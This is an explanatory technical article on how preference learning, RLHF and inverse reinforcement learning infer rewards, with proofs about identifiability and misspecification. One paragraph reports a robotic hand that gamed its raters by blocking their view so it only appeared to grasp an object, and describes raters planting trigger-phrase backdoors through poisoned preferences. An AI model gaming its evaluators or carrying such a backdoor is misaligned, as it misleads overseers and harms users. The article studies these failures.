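# Vulnerabilities of preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning

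## How a system learns a reward from choices and behaviour

Preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) are families of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from what they choose or do. In preference learning, a person picks the better of two outputs or rates each one. IRL uses people's behaviour, such as the routes drivers take to work. Both usually produce a reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and engineers then train a system to act so that this number is high.

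Learning a reward from choices or behaviour is useful because nobody has to write the reward function by hand. Writing one is easy for chess (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) but hard for most things people want. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) borrow the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Few people could state in numbers what makes scrambled eggs good, though most could say which of two plates they would rather eat. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) describes preference learning as one stage of the post-training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is route recommendation in Google Maps.

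*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real example of a person comparing two replies from language models. It comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on such models. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and recent sources are worth checking. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa reply.

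### States, actions and rewards

Researchers describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. The state is the situation in which a choice falls due: here, the user's question together with any earlier conversation. An action is something the system can do in that state, here a complete reply. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and action; in a conversation they describe what the user is likely to write next. The reward function attaches a number to each action in each state. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, which for an assistant means a probability for every possible reply to every question. The discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two turns from now adds 0.81 to the total. The system's task is to find the policy with the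 highest expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$.

Many methods for language models simplify this setup. Liu and colleagues explain that these methods treat each question as independent of the others, so they omit transitions and discounting and assign the reward to a single reply. The reply's later effects on the conversation then count only if the person judging it considered them.

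The true reward function scores outcomes as the people concerned would want them scored, and usually nobody knows it. A method infers the learned reward function from human data, and the system then maximises it. Most failures of these methods result from differences between the two functions.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and looks for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the problem as finding the reward function that best explains the recorded states and actions of an "expert" in a Markov decision process whose reward function is missing. The survey traces the idea to *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998), where the intended uses included modelling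 human and animal behaviour.

According to Arora and Doshi, Russell argued that a reward transfers better than a copy of the expert's actions. A small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, whereas the goal behind it usually still applies. In their best-known example, researchers used recorded data to infer an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the inferred reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. On a much larger scale, Rawat and Rust report that the Google Maps project fitted a reward model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16–24%.

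*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first algorithms for the problem. Two require the expert's whole policy, and the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories. All three assume that the expert behaves optimally. They also need a rule for choosing among rewards, because many rewards fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell preferred rewards under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

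Real people do not behave optimally, and under a strict assumption of optimality a single slip would rule out the correct reward. Later work therefore mostly assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of an option's value. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use, the chance that a person picks option $c$ from a set $C$ is

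$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}.$$

The coefficient β represents how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. If two options' rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one 62% of the time when β is 0.5, 73% when it is 1 and 88% when it is 2.

The rule covers many kinds of behaviour. Jeon and colleagues treat a comparison as a choice between two options and a demonstration as a choice among every trajectory the person could have shown. Switching a robot off also counts as a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. To apply the rule, someone has to specify the set of options. This is easy for a comparison, where both replies are on the screen, but the options for a demonstration have to be guessed because nobody observes everything the person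 could have done. A wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward.

There are at least two ways to justify the formula, and they explain people's choices differently. Jeon and colleagues derive it for a person who settles for a choice that is good enough on average, and about whom the observer assumes as little else as possible. Rawat and Rust describe the derivation economists use, in which the person always takes the best option, but each option's value includes a component that the observer cannot see. If those hidden components follow a particular bell-like distribution (the extreme value distribution), the choice probabilities are exactly the same. So when people split 73 to 27, the minority may have made a mistake, or they may have had good reasons that the data don't record. The formula fits both cases equally well, but a designer who wants to serve people's wishes ought to discount the mistakes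 and respect the reasons.

Someone also has to choose β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting it too high is especially harmful, because the method then treats careless choices as strong evidence of what the person wants.

### From comparisons to a reward model

When there are only two options, the Boltzmann rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. For a question $x$ and replies $A$ and $B$, with β set to 1,

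$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,A))}{\exp(r(x,A)) + \exp(r(x,B))} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the Ramaphosa reply scores 2.4 and the Zuma reply 1.4. The gap is 1, and the model predicts that people will prefer the Ramaphosa reply with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Scores of 102.4 and 101.4 would give the same prediction, since only the gap matters. Fixing β at 1 costs nothing in this setting: doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every reward.

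The two-stage method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by turning this formula into a training target. Engineers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and put in a layer that produces one number. The result is a reward model, $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$. For each comparison it scores the preferred reply $y_w$ and the rejected reply $y_l$, and training adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the loss

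$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right].$$

If a model scores the preferred reply 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the rejected reply scores 1 point higher.

Suppose that 100 people compare the same two replies and 73 choose the Ramaphosa one. The average loss is lowest when the gap equals the logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. The size of the gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer one reply, and only indirectly how much better it is. A trivial improvement that every rater notices produces a wider gap than a major one that half of them miss.

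### Optimising the learned reward

In the second stage the reward model takes the raters' place. The assistant produces replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The target includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the assistant as it stood before this stage:

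$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. To compute it, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new probability and its old one, and averages over the replies that the trained policy gives. The number λ sets the price of moving. (Many papers write β for it, though it has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient.)

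Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the assistant's replies close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the assistant from giving only a few high-scoring answers. Without such a restraint, training can lead to over-optimisation, where the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

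The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\lambda\big)\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, is the starting policy with each reply's probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ) and divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is because, for each question, the objective equals $\lambda \log Z(x)$ minus λ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

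The outcome depends heavily on λ. Suppose the starting assistant gives the Zuma reply 90% of the time and the Ramaphosa reply 10%, and the reward model scores the Ramaphosa reply 1 point higher. With the same data and reward model, the Ramaphosa reply rises to 23% at λ = 1, 45% at λ = 0.5, and more than 99.9% at λ = 0.1. If the reward model had ranked the two replies the wrong way round, a low λ would have almost eliminated the correct reply.

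Nobody computes the solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearrange the equation so that they can train on comparisons without a separate reward model. They call this direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to optimise a learned reward, and it does not change the assistant's parameters. The assistant drafts $n$ replies to the same question, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A larger $n$ means stronger optimisation. The KL divergence from the starting policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 drafts and 3.6 for 100, so researchers can use KL divergence to compare the method with reinforcement learning.

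Choosing the draft that the reward model scores highest also magnifies the model's rare mistakes. If one draft in a hundred contains a quirk that the reward model scores above everything else, a user who gets a single draft sees the quirk 1% of the time. A user who gets the best of 16 drafts sees it 15% of the time, and a user who gets the best of 100 sees it 63% of the time.

### Where failure enters

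Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sort the known problems by the stage at which they arise, and the same division works for IRL. The data may be bad because the choices or ratings do not reflect what people want. The inference from data to reward may go wrong even when every judgement is sound. In the South African example, the preferred reply was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, so a reward for length would predict that choice just as well as a reward for accuracy would. The optimisation may also go wrong, when the search for high scores finds replies that the reward model overrates.

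Failures in preference learning often happen without anyone intending them. Casper and colleagues note that developers often pay raters by the example, which gives raters a reason to hurry. The learner can also cause the failure. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand whose trainers judged it from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. It learned to place itself between the raters' viewpoint and an object, so that they could not tell whether it was really reaching for the object. This required no intention to deceive, because training reinforced whatever won approval. Outsiders or malicious raters can also cause failures deliberately. For example, a rater could plant a hidden behaviour in the finished assistant by preferring harmful replies whenever a certain trigger phrase appears. More careful pay arrangements and instructions would help with hurried raters but would not stop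 malicious ones.

Casper and colleagues also separate problems that better practice could fix within RLHF from fundamental ones that would require a different method. They class poisoning by individual raters as fixable and the problem of honest raters being misled as fundamental, but concede that the distinction is not always clear.

Proofs, controlled experiments, audits and observations of deployed systems can establish different things. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases with unlimited data, which no experiment can supply, but whether a working system meets those assumptions is an empirical question. A controlled experiment can isolate a cause. If the researchers choose the true reward themselves, they can also measure regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best available policy. However, a reward that researchers can write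 down is probably simpler than what people want. An audit of an existing reward model or dataset can establish that a defect is present and how common it is, but only a training run can show whether the defect changes an assistant's behaviour. Observation of deployed systems shows what happened to real users, but seldom why. For instance, Casper and colleagues cite findings that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, and add that the exact cause was still unclear.

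## Proofs that the data do not determine the reward

A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine it uniquely. None of the usual kinds of data fully determines the reward, even when people choose exactly as the method assumes, so collecting more of the same data cannot remove all the ambiguity. Whether the remaining ambiguity does harm depends mostly on where the system will act and how much the observer already knows about how people choose.

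### The rewards that fit a policy

The zero reward fits any behaviour, but it is only a degenerate case. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. They let the reward depend only on the state, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under such a reward, the observed action in each state must lead on average to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this condition from the definition of an optimal policy.

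To write this as a formula, let $P_\pi$ be the table of transition probabilities when the person follows the observed policy, and $P_a$ the table when they take action $a$ everywhere. The value of each state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$. A reward $R$ fits the policy if and only if

$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

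Suppose a cat always goes from the kitchen to the sofa and always stays there. The condition then requires only that the sofa's reward be at least as high as the kitchen's. Rewards of 1 for the sofa and 0 for the kitchen satisfy it, as do 100 and 0, −2 and −3, and 0 and 0. The cat's behaviour therefore doesn't show how much more rewarding the sofa is, or whether it is more rewarding at all.

The zero reward passes only because the condition allows ties. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) exclude it by assuming that the expert takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action the expert never takes must then be strictly worse, so a zero reward fits only an expert who sometimes takes every available action. This is a strong assumption, since a commuter with two equally good routes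 may always take the same one. Skalse and colleagues consider the consequences mild if the assumption is wrong and the aim is to find a good policy. The learned reward would treat the unused route as inferior, but it would not make a bad route optimal.

### Potential shaping

Rewards that look very different can produce the same behaviour without any ties. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied what a designer can add to a reward without changing the best policy. Besides multiplying the reward by a positive number, the designer can choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and set

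$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. To see why this is safe, add up the extra terms along a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential except the starting state's is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The policy does not affect the starting state, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best.

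The cat earns 1 for every step that it begins on the sofa and 0 for every step that it begins in the kitchen, with γ = 0.9. If the sofa has a potential of 10 and the kitchen has a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 9 for jumping onto the sofa, 0 for staying there and −9 for jumping down. A cat that starts in the kitchen, goes to the sofa and stays there earns a discounted total of 9 under either reward. The original reward describes a cat that enjoys lying on the sofa, and the shaped reward describes one that enjoys getting up there and hates getting down, but nobody could tell the two cats apart by watching them. This holds even if the cats are Boltzmann-rational, because shaping does not change the differences between the values of the available actions.

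Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other change to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy. They traced some well-known bugs in reward design to extra rewards that were not based on a potential. For example, a designer might give a robot a reward of 1 for every step towards a goal and no penalty for steps away from it. The robot could then collect more reward by walking back and forth than by reaching the goal. The theorem helps designers but is a problem for IRL, because an observer cannot detect potential shaping from the resulting behaviour.

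### What each kind of data leaves undetermined

Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains for each common kind of data. They assumed unlimited data and finitely many states and actions, and they let the reward depend on the next state as well as the present state and action.

| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
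| The whole policy of a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping, and any shift of reward between an action's possible next states that keeps the action's expected reward the same |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for transitions that can never come up |
| Boltzmann-rational comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Only the rewards for impossible transitions |
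| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | The rewards for impossible transitions and the scale of all rewards; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |

An observer who sees only an optimal expert's trajectories can infer less about the reward than the first row of the table suggests, because those trajectories put almost no constraint on the reward in states the expert never visits.

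Comparisons of fragments can determine the reward exactly when β is known, because they include a choice between taking one step and taking none. Taking no step earns zero reward, so the share of people who prefer the step reveals its reward. Raters who compare two replies to the same question never face such a choice, so their answers determine only the differences between a reward model's scores.

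The last two rows of the table imply that raters who make mistakes can reveal more about the reward than raters who never do. The frequency of Boltzmann-rational mistakes shows how far apart two rewards are, whereas error-free choices show only which is higher. Suppose a bad outcome has reward 0, a middling one has 1, and a good one has either 1.5 or 3. An error-free rater ranks the three outcomes in the same order either way. But a coin flip between bad and good is worth 0.75 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so the ranking does not show whether the coin flip is better than a guaranteed middling outcome. Skalse and colleagues point out that the extra information from mistakes is only as reliable as the assumption that they follow the Boltzmann formula exactly.

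### Acting in a new environment

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the system acts in the same environment the data came from. Skalse and colleagues prove that optimal demonstrations, Boltzmann-rational demonstrations and Boltzmann-rational comparisons all contain enough information to find a policy that is optimal for the true reward. Error-free comparisons may not, for the reason just given. A robot trained on the shaped version of the cat's reward would still take the cat to the sofa. However, the ambiguity causes problems in new environments, and Russell's argument for learning a reward instead of copying a policy was that a reward carries over to them.

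Suppose action *a* leads to X or Y with equal chance, while action *b* always gives a reward of 0.5. An "even" reward gives 1 at both X and Y, and a "lopsided" reward gives 2 at X and 0 at Y. Under both, action *a* is worth 1 on average, so a perfectly rational person picks *a* every time and a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 picks it 62% of the time. No number of observed choices would reveal which reward the person has. If the environment then changes so that *a* always leads to Y, *a* is still worth 1 and remains the better choice under the even reward, but it is worth 0 under the lopsided reward, which makes *b* better. A system that has learned the wrong reward loses 0.5 every time it chooses.

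The gap between the rewards can be arbitrarily large. If the reward is 100 at X and −98 at Y, action *a* is still worth 1 on average in the old environment but −98 in the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any action whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments and any value, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that expected reward in the new environment.

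The theorem applies even to tiny changes, but for those it relies on extreme rewards. If the chances of X and Y at *a* shift from 50–50 to 49–51, rewards of 101 at X and −99 at Y lower the value of *a* from 1 to −1. If both rewards must lie between 0 and 2, the same shift changes the value of *a* by at most 0.02. So the theorem rules out a guarantee without further assumptions, but it does not show that a method restricted to moderate rewards would fail badly after a small change.

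The result also requires the reward to depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, none of it can be shifted between X and Y, and this ambiguity disappears. But an observer who makes that restriction assumes that the person cares about choosing *a* and not about where it leads. In the example, this observer would value *a* at 1 after the change, which is correct if the person has the even reward and wrong if they have the lopsided one.

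Asking raters to compare arriving at X with arriving at Y is a better way to tell the two rewards apart. They will split evenly under the even reward, but 88% will choose X under the lopsided reward at β = 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when two kinds of data each resolve an ambiguity the other leaves open, combining them always leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

### Watching people in several environments

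The observer can also watch the person again after the environment changes. If *a* now always leads to Y, someone with the even reward still favours *a*, while someone with the lopsided reward switches to *b*. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that an observer who sees optimal behaviour under every possible set of transition probabilities can determine the reward up to an added constant and a positive multiple, neither of which affects which behaviour is optimal.

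Real observers will never see every possible environment, but they may not need to. Skalse and Abate report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) reduced the ambiguity by combining environments, for a noisy expert whose reward depends only on the state and action. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) reports later results showing that two environments can be enough if their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. When the reward depends only on the state and action, potential shaping must add the *average* potential of the next state, and that average depends on the transition probabilities. A false reward that matches the expert's behaviour in one environment will therefore usually fail to match it in another.

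Demonstrations are expensive, so Villin and colleagues let the learning algorithm choose where the expert demonstrates next. For a robotics laboratory, for instance, changing an object's weight or friction costs far less than paying a skilled operator. The algorithm first goes through the available environments in turn. Once its estimate of the reward is reliable enough, it picks the environment where another demonstration would be most informative. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in the worst of the available environments falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however many environments there are. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's noise level is known. If the expert is worse than assumed, the guarantee weakens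 in proportion.

### Separating wants from mistakes

If we do not know how people turn their wants into actions, observing them in more environments cannot help us identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward and a planner, which turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. A pair fits the data if running the planner on the reward produces the observed policy.

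A man who orders tea rather than coffee every morning might like tea and choose sensibly. He might prefer coffee and always choose what he likes least. He might have no preferences and order tea by rote. Or he might want only to do whatever he does, so that he gets a reward of 1 for each of his own actions and 0 for any other. Each explanation pairs a reward with a planner, the rule that turns a reward into actions, and all four pairs fit his behaviour perfectly. Any reward can fit any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward is.

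The man who prefers coffee is an example of a general construction. For any planner $p$, define the anti-rational planner $-p$ as the one that treats every reward as its opposite, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R).$$

A rational person and an anti-rational one with the opposite reward behave identically in every environment, because the two reversals cancel. Armstrong and Mindermann use this ambiguity and an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a system adopts, some reward that fits the observed behavior makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

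Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as Occam's razor recommends, does not help here, though it usually weakens theorems of this kind. They use Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Running the planner of a fitting pair on its reward produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A few extra lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair, so degenerate pairs are about as simple as any fitting pair can be. In the degenerate pair for the man who orders by rote, for example, the planner is just the policy and the reward is zero. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, so a person's true reward and its exact opposite are about equally complex.

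Simplicity favours the degenerate pairs only if the correct pair is also clearly more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give qualitative evidence. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A correct planner would have to include the size of that effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds, so even a complete record of behaviour would leave many details to decide. The result about the reversed reward does not depend on this conjecture.

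The argument also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character program, and a preference for simplicity would then select that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. Explanations that are about equally complex can also differ greatly in probability. Under the usual weighting, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference makes the shorter pair about a thousand times as likely. But the proof does not guarantee that the shorter pair is the correct one, since a program that picks the smallest number can be as short as one that picks the largest.

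The false pairs would do different amounts of damage. A system that accepted the reward for doing whatever the man does would copy him, including his mistakes. A zero reward would give it no guidance. The reversed reward is the dangerous one, because a competent system that maximised it would work against him.

### Assumptions from outside the data

People routinely infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable choice, and that they cannot have learned these "normative assumptions" from observation alone. Every working method of reward learning makes some normative assumptions. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* gives the example of RLHF, which assumes that raters' labels reflect the true reward apart from Boltzmann noise. The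 theorem therefore shows that the learned reward always depends partly on the designer's assumptions, not that reward learning must fail. Separate proofs address what happens when the designer's assumption about people is wrong.

Looking inside the decision-maker might replace some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call his bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. Suppose a computer program made her decisions. If it estimated her chances from the cards and called when her chances were good, she would seem to want the money. If it estimated her chances from Bob's confident play and called when her chances were poor, she would seem to want to lose. But the observer has to know what the program's variables stand for, and working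 out the equivalent for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make a weaker assumption about people. They collect behaviour from several imperfect demonstrators and specify how far each one may fall short of the best policy. They then keep every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. These rewards form the feasible reward set, which never grows as demonstrators are added. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the set can come close to the one that a perfect expert's behaviour would give, even if none of them is nearly perfect.

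The declared limits are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A tight limit can exclude the reversed reward, because a competent person's behavior would be far from optimal under that reward, but a limit that is too tight may also exclude the true reward. No limit can exclude a constant reward, because every behavior is optimal under it, so Kim and colleagues still need another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards.

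### When the goal is known

Even an observer who knows an agent's reward cannot always predict its behaviour in a new environment, because the observer may not know what the agent believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that picks whichever of two treatments has the better expected result according to its internal model of the world. The AI could have either of two models. In both, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure, so the two models produce the same record. If every patient also takes a second drug that makes their blood pressure good, treatment 1 works for 80% and treatment 0 for 20% under the first model, while under the second the figures are 40% and 80%. An observer who had seen only the earlier record could not tell which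 treatment the AI would then choose.

Bellot and colleagues also prove exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In this example, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if two probabilities added up to more than 1: the probability that a patient on treatment 1 has good blood pressure and does well, and the probability that a patient on treatment 0 has good blood pressure and does badly. Here they add up to 0.6, so the observer cannot rule it out. The sum can exceed 1 only if more than half of the earlier patients already had good blood pressure, so prediction works best when the new situation was common in the old environment. These results assume that the system's model is correct about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed. Bellot and colleagues prove that even then, an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the system's decisions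 are fair or harmful according to its own model.

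## Proofs and simulations of a wrong model of the human

A method is misspecified if it assumes the wrong rule for how people turn what they want into choices. It will then treat some of their mistakes as things they wanted. More data does not help, because it only increases the method's confidence in the same wrong answer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

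### Temptation and false belief

Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. Someone who discounts like this chooses \$100 now over \$110 tomorrow, but prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the \$100.

In the paper's main example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but ends up in a doughnut shop. Suppose that $k = 1$. A doughnut gives her 10 on arrival and −6 one step later, for a total of 4. The café gives her 2 on arrival and 8 one step later, for a total of 10, which is better for her. When she sets out, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café is one step further along the same road. From there, the doughnut is worth 10/4 − 6/5 = 1.3 to her and the café 2/5 + 8/6 = 1.7, so she heads for the café. At the door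 of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 7 and the café 3.7, so she goes in.

Suppose an observer sees Alice choose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. Under a Boltzmann model with β = 1, these choices imply that doughnuts give her more reward, by log 2 or about 0.7, and an assistant trained on that reward would steer her towards them. When Evans and colleagues applied a model that allows for temptation to three such episodes, it gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. This is weak evidence, as expected from three meals, but it favours the café. A model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

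A person's route can reveal more about their preferences than their destination does. In the paper's map, an identical doughnut shop is closer to Alice's starting point than the one she visits. If she had only wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the closer shop, so her longer walk suggests that she was heading for the café and gave in on the way. Her friend Beth foresees the temptation and takes a detour to avoid the doughnut shop. But if a noodle shop near Beth's route is closed, she may instead have gone that way because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. A method that assumes she knew would miss this explanation, and so would get no evidence from her walk about whether she likes noodles.

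Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of the two walks. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's route and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. The walkers were invented, and participants had already seen evidence that the walker liked the café, so the experiment tests whether the model's inferences match people's, not whether it finds anyone's real preferences. The model could infer temptation only because its designers had included it among the possible explanations.

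### Which mismatches are harmless

A model of people can be useful without being exactly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which mismatches the three most common models tolerate when the method has unlimited data. Their weaker standard requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

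| Assumption about the person | Mismatches that preserve the best policies | Mismatches that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None; the ranking is not recoverable even if the assumption is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong value of β |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour (maximum causal entropy) | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus |

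The Boltzmann model can meet the weaker standard even when it misdescribes the person, because it assigns the highest value to the action they take most often in each state. If that action is always the best one, the inferred best policy is correct, however the person's mistakes are distributed. Alice does not meet this condition, because she usually does the wrong thing at the door of the doughnut shop.

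The full ranking matters when the best option is unavailable. Suppose someone picks the best of three options 50% of the time, the middling one 10% and the worst 40%, perhaps because the worst has attractive packaging. A Boltzmann method correctly puts the best option first but ranks the worst above the middling one. If the best option sells out, a system that maximises the learned reward will buy the worst.

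A wrong β is tolerable only with unlimited data from someone who really is Boltzmann-rational, because it then rescales the rewards without changing any ranking. With only a few choices, overestimating β can still do the harm that *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports.

### Errors about patience and about the world

Alice's discounting differs in kind from what most methods assume, but assuming the right kind of discounting with the wrong rate also causes errors. Suppose a task costs 5 now and pays 6 at the next step. Someone with a discount factor of 0.8 values it at −5 + 0.8 × 6 = −0.2 and is slightly inclined to refuse. An observer who knows the cost but assumes a factor of 0.95 would infer from the same behaviour that the payment is worth only 5.05 to them, mistaking impatience for weaker interest in the payment.

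The error in this example is moderate, but even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct policy, although Skalse and Abate expected in 2023 that it would lead to one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. The paper proves that, for all three common models, any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out a guarantee that the distance between the true and inferred rewards is below 0.5. The only exception is an environment in which actions make no difference to what happens next.

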